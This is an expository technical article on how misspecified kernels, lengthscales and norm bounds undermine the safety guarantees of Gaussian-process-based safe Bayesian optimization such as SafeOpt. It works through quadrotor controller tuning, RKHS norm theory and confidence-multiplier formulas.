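# Kernel and hyperparameter misspecification in Gaussian process safety models

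## How a Gaussian process decides which inputs are safe to try

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, used to model a quantity that can be measured at only a few inputs. Given those measurements, the GP provides a mean prediction at every other input and a standard deviation that expresses its uncertainty. Bayesian optimization uses this model to choose each new measurement, aiming to find the input with the best value in few trials. In safe Bayesian optimization, some inputs are dangerous and nobody knows beforehand which ones, so the algorithm also uses the GP to decide which untried inputs are safe enough to try. That decision is only as reliable as the GP's uncertainty estimate, which depends on the user's assumptions about the function and the measurement noise. Misspecification is a mismatch between those assumptions and the actual function and noise.

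### Tuning a drone without crashing it

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. The controller had two adjustable numbers, called gains, one multiplying the drone's position error and the other its velocity. In each trial, the real drone had to move one metre, and a formula converted five seconds of recorded motion into one performance score. The candidates were a grid of 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, deliberately including positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The team knew that the pair (−0.4, −0.4) flew stably but badly, and they set the safety threshold slightly below its performance.

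An ordinary Bayesian optimization algorithm would have started with the gains (0.1, 0.1), where the model was most uncertain, and these make the drone unstable. The safe algorithm found a much better controller in 30 flights without ever trying a pair of gains below the threshold. To do so, it had to infer from flights with a few pairs that an untried pair would stay above the threshold.

### The prediction and the kernel behind it

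Write x for an input (here a pair of gains), f(x) for its true score and y for a noisy measurement of that score. After t measurements, and with a prior mean of zero, the GP's mean and variance at an untried x are

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

The kernel k(x, x′) gives the assumed strength of the relationship between the values at two inputs. The vector kₜ(x) holds the kernel's value between x and each input already tried, so it measures how relevant each past flight is to x. The matrix Kₜ holds the same quantity for every pair of tried inputs, and its inverse prevents two nearly identical flights from counting as two independent pieces of evidence. The noise variance λ, multiplied by the identity matrix I, reduces the influence of any single measurement. The mean is therefore a weighted sum of the past measurements yₜ. The variance is k(x, x),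 the uncertainty before any data, minus the uncertainty about x that the measurements remove.

The measured scores appear only in the first formula. The standard deviation depends on where the drone has flown and on the kernel, not on the scores. If the scores vary far more than the kernel allows for, the bounds do not widen unless someone changes the model's hyperparameters.

Those numbers are the hyperparameters. The signal variance κ² sets the expected size of the function's values. Before any data, the model puts probability 0.68 on a value between −κ and κ. The noise variance λ accounts for differences in score between flights with the same gains, caused, for example, by slightly different starting positions. The lengthscale ℓ is the distance over which the function is assumed to change appreciably, so a long lengthscale means a slowly varying function. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig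 (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, point out that the ratio κ/ℓ determines how steep the function can plausibly be under the model.

Two standard kernels recur throughout this literature. With r for the distance between two inputs, the squared-exponential (SE) kernel and the Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν = 3/2 are

SE: k(r) = κ² exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

Matérn, ν = 3/2: k(r) = κ² (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

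The SE kernel describes functions with derivatives of every order. On a one-dimensional input, a random function drawn from it rises through zero 1/(2πℓ) times per unit of distance on average, where ℓ is the lengthscale. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, report that the statistician Michael Stein considers such smoothness unrealistic for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn family instead. The Matérn parameter ν sets the smoothness: the random function has k derivatives (in the mean-square sense) exactly when ν is greater than k. At ν = 1/2 it is continuous but very jagged, at ν = 3/2 it has one derivative, and as ν goes to infinity the Matérn kernel becomes the SE kernel. Rasmussen and Williams add that a finite set of noisy data probably cannot distinguish ν = 7/2 from anything smoother. Users therefore tend to choose the smoothness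 by judgement, and may never see data that contradicts their choice.

The width of the bounds depends on the assumed lengthscale as well as the data. The drone's kernel is a Matérn with ν = 3/2 and a lengthscale of 0.05 for both gains. Suppose one flight has measured the score at some pair of gains without noise, and the algorithm is considering a pair that differs by 0.05 in one gain. The assumed correlation between the two scores is 0.48, and the standard deviation at the new pair is still 88% of its value before any data. With a lengthscale of 0.1, the correlation would be 0.78 and the standard deviation 62% of its value before any data, so the same measurement would give bounds almost a third narrower.

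### From a standard deviation to a safe set

A safe optimization algorithm turns the prediction into an interval, μ(x) ± βσ(x), where the confidence multiplier β sets the width. The drone experiment used β = 2. A single Gaussian variable falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, but a safety proof requires the interval to contain the true function at every input and after every measurement, all at once. The theoretical values of β for this purpose are often too large to allow any exploration. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, knew of no earlier implementation that used them instead of a rule of thumb. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016), a constant β roughly limits the probability of failure at each step, but not over the whole run.

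Most of this work builds on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). The user supplies a finite set of inputs, a kernel, a safety threshold h, a Lipschitz constant L (an upper limit on how much the function's value can change per unit of distance) and an initial set S₀ of inputs known to be safe.

1. The algorithm computes the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) at every input and intersects it with the intervals from all earlier rounds. The result is a lower bound LCB(x) and an upper bound UCB(x) that can only tighten.
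2. It expands the safe set. An input x′ becomes certified if some input x that is already in the safe set satisfies LCB(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two. In words: even if f(x) is as low as the bound permits, and f falls as steeply as L permits on the way to x′, the value at x′ still reaches the threshold.
3. Within the safe set it picks out the potential maximizers, the inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound found anywhere in the set. Any other safe input cannot be the best one, provided the bounds hold.
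4. It also picks out the potential expanders. An input x qualifies if a measurement as high as UCB(x) would certify at least one new input by the rule of step 2.
5. Among all maximizers and expanders it queries the input with the widest interval, records the noisy value and updates the GP.

For a drone with one pair of gains known to be safe, the early flights cluster around that pair. Later flights spread outwards because the widest intervals usually lie at the edge of the safe set. Sui and colleagues proved that, if L is correct, the noise behaves as assumed and β is large enough for the true function, every queried input is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, for a user-chosen δ. The safe set never shrinks in this scheme, which helps the proof but also means that an input certified by mistake stays certified.

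Few users know L. Setting it too low lets unsafe inputs in, and setting it too high stalls the search. Sui and colleagues noted that one can drop L in practice and certify every input x whose own lower bound meets the threshold, LCB(x) ≥ h. Berkenkamp and colleagues flew the drone with this version. To find expanders, the algorithm adds an imaginary noise-free measurement at the upper bound and counts how many new inputs the updated GP would certify. The 2016 paper proves that this version stays safe under the same conditions on β, the noise and the function's complexity, but the proof that it explores everything reachable no longer holds. Without L, extrapolation also depends entirely on the kernel, because only the GP's standard deviation limits how far safety extends from a certified input to its neighbours. The calculation above showed how much doubling the lengthscale can reduce that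 standard deviation.

### Random functions and fixed functions

A claim that an interval holds "with 95% probability" can mean two different things, and a safety argument is flawed if it switches from one meaning to the other.

The Bayesian interpretation treats the function itself as random. The GP prior describes how likely each function is, and the data update this prior to a posterior. A 95% credible set is any set that, by definition, contains 95% of the model's posterior probability, regardless of how the real drone behaves.

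The frequentist reading treats the function as fixed but unknown, and only the noise as random. If the same drone made the same series of 30 flights a thousand times, with fresh measurement errors each time, frequentist coverage would be the share of those series in which the set contains the drone's true score function. Fiedler and colleagues place SafeOpt in this frequentist setting because the user wants a guarantee for one particular machine rather than an average over all the machines the prior might generate.

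If the true function were drawn from the prior, the coverage of a 95% credible set, averaged over such draws, would be 95%. If the kernel is wrong, the set still holds 95% of the posterior probability, but its coverage of the true function can be far lower, even zero, and this can't be seen from the posterior formulas alone.

### When a broken bound does harm

A bound violation occurs when the true function lies outside the confidence bounds at some input. A safety violation occurs when the algorithm tries an input whose true value is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the lower bound at some pair of gains is 0.3. If the true score there is 0.1, the bound has failed but the flight is safe. If the true score is −0.1, the algorithm has wrongly certified the pair as safe, but a safety violation occurs only if it then tries that pair. A bound violation can also mislead the search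 without creating danger at that input, either because the true function is above the upper bound or because the algorithm never certifies the input as safe.

In the version without a Lipschitz constant, the algorithm tries an input outside the initial safe set only if its lower bound is at or above h, so an unsafe trial there always means that the true function lay below the lower bound. But a bound violation need not lead to an unsafe trial. Counting bound violations will therefore usually overstate the danger, and an experiment that reports no safety violations may still have run on invalid bounds. The 30 clean flights don't show whether the bounds were valid, and nobody knew the drone's true score function well enough to check.

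Several mistakes can make the bounds too narrow. A lengthscale that is too long, or a signal variance that is too small, leaves the model overconfident at untried inputs. A kernel that is too smooth rules out kinks and sudden drops that the real function may have. The norm bound B, which the user assumes is at least as large as the function's RKHS norm (its complexity as measured by the kernel), may be too small. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no way to derive a valid bound from the knowledge they usually have. If the noise is larger than assumed, or larger in some regions than in others, the model gives too much weight to measurements that look good by chance. A stationary kernel, one that depends only on the difference between two inputs, applies the same lengthscale everywhere,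 even if the function is flat around the starting point and steep at the edge of the safe region.

### Why safe exploration is more exposed

All of these mistakes also occur in ordinary Bayesian optimization, where they mostly waste time. The algorithm measures a few poor inputs, the user refits the hyperparameters as data come in, and the search recovers. Even constrained optimization, which looks for a good input that satisfies some unknown constraint, usually tolerates violations along the way. For some robots, too, a crash is only a failed trial. SafeOpt is meant for cases in which a single unsafe trial may wreck the machine or injure a patient. Fiedler and colleagues stress that such cases do not allow a tuning phase, because adjusting β based on how often it fails would require the failures that the algorithm is meant to prevent.

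SafeOpt's choice of queries adds to the risk of a safety violation. It tends to evaluate inputs near the edge of the safe set, where an error in the bounds is most likely to matter, and a single lower bound that is too high can lead it to evaluate an unsafe input.

The user also cannot safely rely on fitting the hyperparameters during the run. Berkenkamp and colleagues kept them fixed throughout their flights because the fitted values depend on the data the algorithm has chosen to collect, which is known to give poor results in Bayesian optimization, and because the resulting intervals are no longer guaranteed to contain the true function. The earliest tests of SafeOpt avoided the problem. Sui and colleagues drew their synthetic functions from the same kind of GP that the algorithm used as its model. For an application to spinal cord stimulation in rats, they fitted the kernel to 351 recorded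 stimulations, but someone starting up a new machine would have no such data.

The remaining option is to choose cautious hyperparameters in advance. The 2015 drone paper recommends large signal and noise variances and short lengthscales, on the grounds that a conservative guess is usually possible even when an accurate one is not. This requires more flights, since a model that assumes less learns less from each one. When the same group later tuned a nonlinear controller, they again set the lengthscales to 0.05 to encourage cautious exploration, and these values proved conservative for the real drone.

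## The proof behind the safety bound, and what a wrong norm or lengthscale does to it

Short lengthscales and large variances are a sensible precaution, but they don't guarantee safety on their own. SafeOpt's guarantee rests on a theorem about how large β must be for one fixed function f. To apply it, the user has to know that f belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the chosen kernel and supply a valid bound B on its norm in that space. Both conditions depend on the lengthscale. With the wrong lengthscale, a function whose norm should be about 1 can have a norm of almost 8, or an infinite one.

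### The functions attached to a kernel

Hold one argument of the kernel fixed at a location z, and k(x, z) becomes a function of x. For the SE and Matérn kernels it is a bump centred at z. The RKHS contains every weighted sum of such bumps, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, zᵢ), and the limits of such sums. For a finite sum the squared norm is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

A single bump with signal variance 1 therefore has norm 1. A function that falls steeply over a short distance needs large weights of opposite sign, which makes its norm large.

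The norm comes from an inner product, written ⟨·, ·⟩. The inner product of f with the bump centred at x is f(x).

f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩

The value f(x) is the inner product of f and k(x, ·), and an inner product can't exceed the product of the two norms (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x). With a signal variance of 1, a function's norm is at least its largest absolute value.

For stationary kernels, Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, uses an equivalent formula based on Fourier transforms:

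‖f‖² = ∫ |f̂(ξ)|² / K̂(ξ) dξ

Here f̂(ξ) measures how strongly f oscillates at frequency ξ, and K̂(ξ) is the weight of that frequency in the kernel. The norm is large when f oscillates at frequencies that have little weight in the kernel.

The posterior mean of a zero-mean GP always belongs to the RKHS, but random functions drawn from the same GP almost surely do not, as *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) points out. They are too rough, and their norm is infinite. A theorem about functions with norm at most B therefore does not cover functions drawn from the model's own prior, so the Bayesian interpretation of an interval needs a separate proof.

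### The bound without noise

We first assume that the measurements are exact. The GP mean at an untried input x is then a weighted sum of true values, μ(x) = Σᵢ qᵢ f(xᵢ), with weights q = K⁻¹k(x), where K and k(x) are the matrix Kₜ and the vector kₜ(x) from the earlier GP formulas. The short proof in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser, 2024) has three steps.

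1. Replace each function value with an inner product. The error becomes f(x) − μ(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − Σᵢ qᵢ k(·, xᵢ)⟩.
2. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The error is at most ‖f‖ times the norm of k(·, x) − Σᵢ qᵢ k(·, xᵢ).
3. Expand the square of that second norm. It equals k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x), which is the GP's variance σ²(x).

The result holds at every input, with no probability involved:

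|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ σ(x)

The standard deviation at x is thus also the largest error that a function of norm 1 can cause there. The kernel has to be right for Step 1, because f must belong to the RKHS of the kernel in use, with the lengthscale actually used. At the end, the user replaces the unknown ‖f‖ with the norm bound B.

The signal variance and B are interchangeable at this stage. Multiplying the signal variance by 4 doubles σ(x) and halves every norm, so their product stays the same. Underestimating the signal variance therefore does the same damage as underestimating B.

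Bull shows that some function attains the bound exactly. Here, one such function is zero at every input already tried and falls to −Bσ(x) at x. All the measurements would be zero, so the GP mean would be zero everywhere and the data would not show the drop. If β is smaller than B, the lower confidence bound at x lies above the function's true value.

### Adding noise

Each real measurement is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where εᵢ is the noise. Because the GP mean is linear in the measurements, the error splits into two parts. One is the error that would remain if the measurements were exact and the GP still smoothed them with noise variance λ. The argument above bounds it by Bσ(x). The other is the noise that reaches the prediction, k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹ε. A second use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

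|k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹ε| ≤ (σ(x)/√λ) · √(εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε)

The last factor does not depend on x, so bounding it bounds the error at all inputs at once, as the safety proof requires.

That limit has to hold throughout the run. The algorithm chooses its inputs based on earlier noisy scores, so the proof cannot treat K as independent of the noise. Instead, it uses a positive random quantity that grows when the noise repeatedly shifts the prediction in the same direction, and whose expected value never exceeds 1. The probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Averaging this quantity over all directions with Gaussian weights produces a determinant in the final formula.

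This step requires the noise to be R-sub-Gaussian, meaning that, given the past, its mean is zero and its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise that stays between −R and R qualifies. The step also requires a kernel fixed in advance. If the user refits the lengthscale during the run, K depends on the noise in a way the proof does not allow.

### Three formulas for the multiplier

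Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, derived the multiplier that the original SafeOpt paper used. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, replaced it with a smaller one. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a third, which follows from a result in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. With t for the round and δ for the permitted probability of failure, the three are

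Srinivas and colleagues: β = √(2B² + 150 ln³(t/δ) · ln det(I + K/λ))

Chowdhury and Gopalan: β = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Abbasi-Yadkori: β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)^(1/2) / δ))

The maximum information gain γₜ₋₁ is half the largest value of ln det(I + K/λ) over all choices of t − 1 inputs. It can be hard to compute, and it makes the interval wider than the data warrant. Abbasi-Yadkori's formula uses only the inputs that the algorithm has tried. The determinant should have an exponent of ½. One displayed formula in the March 2024 preprint of Fiedler and colleagues omits this exponent, although the algebra that follows includes it. The omission makes the interval wider than necessary but still safe.

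The multipliers differ greatly in size. For a kernel with signal variance 1, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, a single measurement, δ = 0.01 and R = √λ = 0.1, Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier is B + 3.7. The formula of Srinivas and colleagues gives more than 250 even if B is negligible, so it would block all exploration. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem does not apply directly because it requires λ to be at least 1.

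In Abbasi-Yadkori's formula, λ need not equal the true noise variance. If the user sets it too low, σ(x) shrinks but R/√λ rises. R, however, must be a true upper limit on the noise. A β fixed at 2 does not depend on R or B.

Molodchyk and colleagues obtain a tighter interval by giving the noise part its own standard deviation and the multiplier √(2 ln(2/δ)), which does not grow with the data. Their theorem covers one input at a time and does not allow for inputs chosen in response to earlier noise, a case they leave to future work. Their bound therefore can't yet replace β in SafeOpt's proof.

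### What a wrong lengthscale does to the norm

Let d be the number of inputs that the user can adjust, two in the case of the drone's gains. Multiplying the lengthscale θ by a factor c changes the kernel's Fourier transform to

K̂_cθ(ξ) = cᵈ K̂_θ(cξ)

A longer lengthscale moves the weight of K̂ from high frequencies to low ones. Bull's formula for the norm divides by K̂, so the effect on ‖f‖ depends on which frequencies f contains.

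Making the lengthscale too short is a milder error than making it too long. Bull proves that if f has a finite norm at lengthscale θ, it also has one at any shorter lengthscale θ′, and that the norm grows by at most a factor of (θ/θ′)^(d/2). Slowly varying functions come closest to this bound, because the kernel's spectrum loses the most weight at low frequencies. For the drone, halving both lengthscales at most doubles the norm.

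A user who shortens the lengthscales as a precaution should therefore also raise B, or the theorem no longer applies. In practice, the standard deviation usually grows too, which makes up for some or all of the missing margin, but the general guarantee is weaker. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) prove in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* that the standard deviation at the longer lengthscale is at most (θ/θ′)^(d/2) times the one at the shorter. They add that a smaller factor often suffices, for example with the SE kernel.

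The exponent d/2 makes the correction large when there are many inputs. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* uses ten lengthscales between 0.1 and 10, each about 1.67 times the one before. With ten inputs, moving to the next smaller lengthscale can multiply the norm by 13.

Increasing the lengthscale is more dangerous than decreasing it. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, Bull shows that f still has a finite norm after the lengthscale grows by a factor c, but the norm can rise in proportion to c^ν. His lemma covers a wider class of kernels and leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified, but the Fourier transforms of the Matérn kernels show that it is 1 for them. With ν = 3/2, a lengthscale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to 4^1.5 = 8, and with ν = 5/2 by up to 32. Rapidly oscillating functions come close to these limits, while the norm of a slowly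 varying function may fall.

If the function oscillates rapidly, the longer lengthscale makes σ(x) smaller and also makes the old B too small, so the user multiplies an understated standard deviation by an understated β.

With an SE kernel, even a modest increase in lengthscale can make a function's norm infinite. The kernel's Fourier transform falls off like exp(−2π²θ²ξ²), so when the lengthscale increases, the ratio of the old transform to the new one grows without bound at high frequencies. For example, the function exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 under an SE kernel with signal variance 1 and lengthscale 1. With lengthscale θ instead, the function's squared norm is 1/(θ√(2 − θ²)) for θ < √2 (about 1.41). The norm is 1.9 at θ = 1.4 and infinite for every θ ≥ √2.

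An overestimate of 42% has thus removed a perfectly smooth function from the RKHS, and no choice of B can repair the proof. Fiedler and colleagues warn of this case: the user may have picked the right family of kernels and still have a function outside the space, because of the lengthscale alone. (A function rougher than the kernel allows is outside it at any lengthscale.)

If a Matérn lengthscale could be four times too long, multiplying B by 8 can in principle cover the error for ν = 3/2. No such correction exists for the SE kernel, which is a reason to prefer the Matérn family regardless of how smooth one thinks the real function is.

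### One measurement and two lengthscales

A small example shows the error in a single decision. The kernel is SE with signal variance 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The algorithm has measured y = 1 at x = 0 and must decide whether to certify the candidate x = 1, using β = 2 and a safety threshold of 0.

| | Lengthscale 4 | Lengthscale 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed correlation between f(0) and f(1) | 0.97 | 0.61 |
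| Mean at x = 1 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation at x = 1 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Lower bound at x = 1 | 0.43 | −0.99 |
| Decision | certify | refuse |
| Model's probability that f(1) is below 0 | 0.01% | 23% |
| Greatest distance that the algorithm certifies | 1.84 | 0.46 |

If the function comes from the model with lengthscale 1, a user who assumes a lengthscale of 4 accepts a trial with almost a one-in-four chance of being unsafe. Under the assumed model, that chance is about one in 7,000. The user can't detect the error from the data, because a single measurement of 1 is equally likely under both models.

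The same example works for a fixed function. Among functions that equal 1 at x = 0 and have fallen to the threshold by x = 1, the smallest possible norm is 1.26 with lengthscale 1 and 4.06 with lengthscale 4. A norm bound of 2 therefore allows the drop under the shorter lengthscale but rules it out under the longer one. The function that achieves the 1.26 has an infinite norm at lengthscale 4 because it is a sum of two bumps of width 1.

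A larger multiplier β would have prevented this mistake. With B = 1.5 and δ = 0.01, Abbasi-Yadkori's formula gives β = 5.2, and the algorithm does not certify x = 1 at either lengthscale. But a larger β does not correct the error in the lengthscale. The kernel depends on distance only through the ratio of distance to lengthscale, so the lengthscale of 4 still lets the algorithm certify inputs four times as far away, 0.64 instead of 0.16.

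### Why B is hard to choose

Knowing how fast a drone's score can change, or what range it can take, does not give an engineer a value for B. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and one input, Bull's results imply that the norm that B bounds is equivalent to one built from the function and its first two derivatives. Limiting the slope does not limit the second derivative, because a ripple with a tiny height and a gentle slope can still have very large curvature if its wavelength is short enough. For the SE kernel, the norm depends on derivatives of every order.

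B also changes with the kernel and lengthscale, so it is not a property of the machine that someone could look up or reuse from another model. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the RKHS norm, including limits over finite sets of inputs, weighted sums of coefficients and the Fourier integral. They found that all of them are useful for theory, but none turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. They think this gap has attracted little attention partly because most other kernel methods do not need the number. For instance, proving how fast a support vector machine learns only requires that the target function belong to the RKHS.

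Noise-free data give a lower limit on ‖f‖, but safety requires an upper one. The smallest norm of any RKHS function that passes through the data is at most ‖f‖, and it never falls as data are added. Bull explains that every estimate of the norm must sometimes fail badly, because f may appear to have a tiny norm and yet have a spike where nobody has measured. Methods that estimate B from data must therefore add an assumption that excludes such spikes.

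Choosing a very large B as a precaution does not work either. Suppose the safety threshold is 0, the SE kernel has signal variance 1, and a noise-free measurement at some input gives 1. The bound then certifies only inputs within a distance of about ℓ/B, where ℓ is the lengthscale. With B = 100, that is one hundredth of a lengthscale. If the nearest input in SafeOpt's finite set is farther away, the measurement adds no new inputs to the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues describe such an algorithm as "getting stuck". They add that users have no way to judge whether a given B is cautious or excessive, and a B that is too low leads to unsafe trials in simulation.

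Recent work on control still treats B as known. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) present a controller that collects new data whenever it can no longer find a control input that is certain to be safe. They prove that the system stays safe with high probability and demonstrate the method on a simulated car and quadcopter. The proof assumes a known norm bound for every component of the unknown dynamics and uses a multiplier of Chowdhury and Gopalan's form. They acknowledge that this assumption depends on choosing the kernels correctly, and refer to other methods for reducing the effect of a wrong kernel.

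Molodchyk and colleagues tested their tighter interval on a simulated system with one input and an SE kernel, using B = 3. They got this value by fitting a weighted sum of bumps to the true function and computing the norm of the fit, which requires knowing the function. Strictly, no finite B is valid in their example, because the true function is a cubic polynomial. Every function in an SE kernel's RKHS is analytic, so its values on an interval determine it on the whole line. It must also be square-integrable over that line, and a cubic is not. If the fitted function is as close to the cubic as they intended, the resulting error in the bounds is probably small.

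## Theorems on kernels that are too smooth or too rough

The cubic polynomial is one of many ordinary functions that lie outside the RKHS of an SE kernel. The RKHS of a Matérn kernel contains far more functions, but ν limits how rough they can be. A function rougher than that limit has an infinite norm whatever the lengthscale, so no choice of B can bound it. Mathematicians have mostly studied this case as the number of measurements grows. The GP mean often still converges to the true function, but the standard deviation shrinks at a rate set by the assumed smoothness, which can be much faster than the error shrinks.

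### Which functions each kernel admits

The weight that a Matérn kernel gives to frequency ξ falls off like |ξ|^−(2ν+d). By the Fourier formula for the norm, a function f therefore belongs to the RKHS exactly when

∫ (1 + |ξ|²)^(ν+d/2) |f̂(ξ)|² dξ < ∞

This condition defines the Sobolev space of order ν + d/2. When the order is a whole number, the space consists of the functions whose derivatives up to that order are square-integrable.

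With one input, the formula gives the following limits. A kink is a sudden change in slope, and a break in curvature is a sudden change in the second derivative.

| Kernel | Order of the RKHS | Admits a kink? | Admits a break in curvature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 2 | no | yes |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 3 | no | no |
| SE | analytic functions only | no | no |

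None of them admits a jump in the function's value.

For the SE kernel, the high frequencies of f must decay at least as fast as a Gaussian, so the Taylor series of f around any point converges everywhere and equals f. This makes f analytic, and an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. So f can't match a controller's score that stays exactly constant over a range of gains while a motor is at its limit, and drops outside that range.

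### Why a GP's own draws lie outside its RKHS

The earlier observation that random draws from a GP have infinite norm follows from a short calculation. Choose functions e₁, e₂, … in the RKHS that have norm 1, are orthogonal to each other and together span the space. A draw from the GP is then

f(x) = z₁e₁(x) + z₂e₂(x) + …

with independent standard normal weights zᵢ. Its squared norm is z₁² + z₂² + …, an infinite sum of terms that average 1. The first 100 terms alone give a norm of about 10, and the sum has no limit. The value f(x) stays finite because the eᵢ(x) shrink quickly enough.

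For Matérn kernels, Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, cite a more precise result. With probability 1, a draw belongs to every Sobolev space of order below ν and to none of order ν or above. The RKHS has order ν + d/2, so draws are d/2 orders less smooth than its members. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, cover this and many other links between the two at book length.

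A user who wants the norm-based theorem to cover such draws therefore needs a rougher kernel than the one that generates them. Suppose an engineer thinks the drone's score function looks like a draw from a Matérn GP with ν = 3/2. If the function has two gains as inputs, a Matérn kernel needs ν below 1/2 for its RKHS to contain such draws, and with three or more inputs no Matérn kernel is rough enough.

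### The error and the standard deviation shrink at different rates

Let ν be the smoothness of the kernel in use and ν₀ that of the true kernel. We again start with exact measurements. Two distances describe how the n measured inputs are spread. The fill distance h is the greatest distance from any input in the domain to the nearest measured one, and the separation radius q is half the smallest distance between two measured inputs. The mesh ratio is ρ = h/q. The inputs are evenly spread, or quasi-uniform, if ρ stays below some constant as n grows, as it does for a regular grid. In that case, h shrinks like n^(−1/d).

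Karvonen and colleagues show that, for evenly spread inputs, the standard deviation at an unmeasured input shrinks like n^(−ν/d). This rate depends on the kernel in use, not on the true function.

Tuo and Wang (2019), in *Kriging Prediction with Isotropic Matérn Correlations*, studied the error when a user interpolates a draw from a Matérn GP of smoothness ν₀ with a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν. ("Kriging" is the geostatistics term for GP prediction.) If ν is at least ν₀ and the n inputs are evenly spread over a d-dimensional domain, the average error is of the exact order n^(−ν₀/d), and the largest error over the domain is greater by a factor of √(log n). The true kernel would give the same rates, so an over-smooth kernel reduces accuracy only a little, which they present as good news for people who use the GP only for prediction.

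For safety, what counts is the error divided by σ(x). A fixed function shows how large this ratio can get. Take a function with norm 1 under the true kernel that is zero at every measured input and as far from zero as possible at x. By the result on exact measurements in the previous section, its distance from zero at x is the standard deviation that the true kernel would give there. The measurements are all zero, so the GP mean is zero whichever kernel the user has chosen. In the worst case, the ratio therefore grows like

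n^(−ν₀/d) / n^(−ν/d) = n^((ν−ν₀)/d)

With ν = 5/2, ν₀ = 3/2 and one input, increasing the number of measurements from 10 to 100 reduces the worst-case error by a factor of 10^1.5 (about 32) and the standard deviation by a factor of 10^2.5 (about 316). The ratio of error to standard deviation therefore grows tenfold, so if β = 2 was just enough at 10 measurements, 100 measurements require β = 20. For the largest error of a random draw, Tuo and Wang's logarithmic factor raises the tenfold growth to about fourteenfold. Karvonen and colleagues obtain the same exponent, as an upper limit, for the error in a GP's estimate of an integral. These are rates for large n with unspecified constants, so the figures at 10 points are only a guide.

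A larger B can compensate for a wrong Matérn lengthscale, but if the smoothness is wrong, the required multiplier keeps growing as data are added.

Convergence of the mean also does not justify the intervals when the user refits the hyperparameters. In *Convergence of Gaussian Process Regression with Estimated Hyper-parameters*, Teckentrup (2019) proves that the mean converges to a fixed target function however the user estimates the hyperparameters, provided that the estimates stay away from zero and infinity and the inputs fill the domain evenly enough. The theorem assumes exact measurements. It also gives an upper bound on the standard deviation, which shows that σ(x) tends to zero but not that it stays as large as the error. Teckentrup points out that reducing the signal variance can make σ(x) arbitrarily small without changing the error.

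### What fitting the signal variance repairs

Karvonen and colleagues asked how far fitting can repair the width of the intervals. They keep the lengthscale and ν fixed and estimate only the scale κ, the square root of the signal variance, by maximizing the marginal likelihood (the probability density that the model gives the observed data). With exact measurements the estimate has a simple form:

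κ̂ = ‖μ‖ / √n

Here ‖μ‖ is the norm of the GP mean under the kernel with signal variance 1. If the true function is too rough for the RKHS, this norm grows without limit as the measurements fill the domain. The fitted scale κ̂ rises only if the norm grows faster than √n, which happens when the function is rougher than the model's draws. The scale stays roughly constant if the function is about as rough as those draws and falls if it is smoother, even if it is outside the RKHS. A draw from the true GP is rougher than the model's draws whenever ν is greater than ν₀, and for a function about as rough as such a draw, κ̂ grows roughly like n^((ν−ν₀)/d). A fixed scale understates the error by this same factor, so in the example above κ̂ would rise about tenfold and make up for most of the loss.

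They prove a weaker result, that the error can outgrow the fitted standard deviation by a factor of at most about √n, however much too smooth the kernel is. They call this "slow" overconfidence. The proof requires evenly spread inputs and a function that has one definite degree of smoothness and vanishes near the edge of the domain. In their simulations, the intervals did not seem to shrink as fast as the bound allows, though they describe this evidence as limited.

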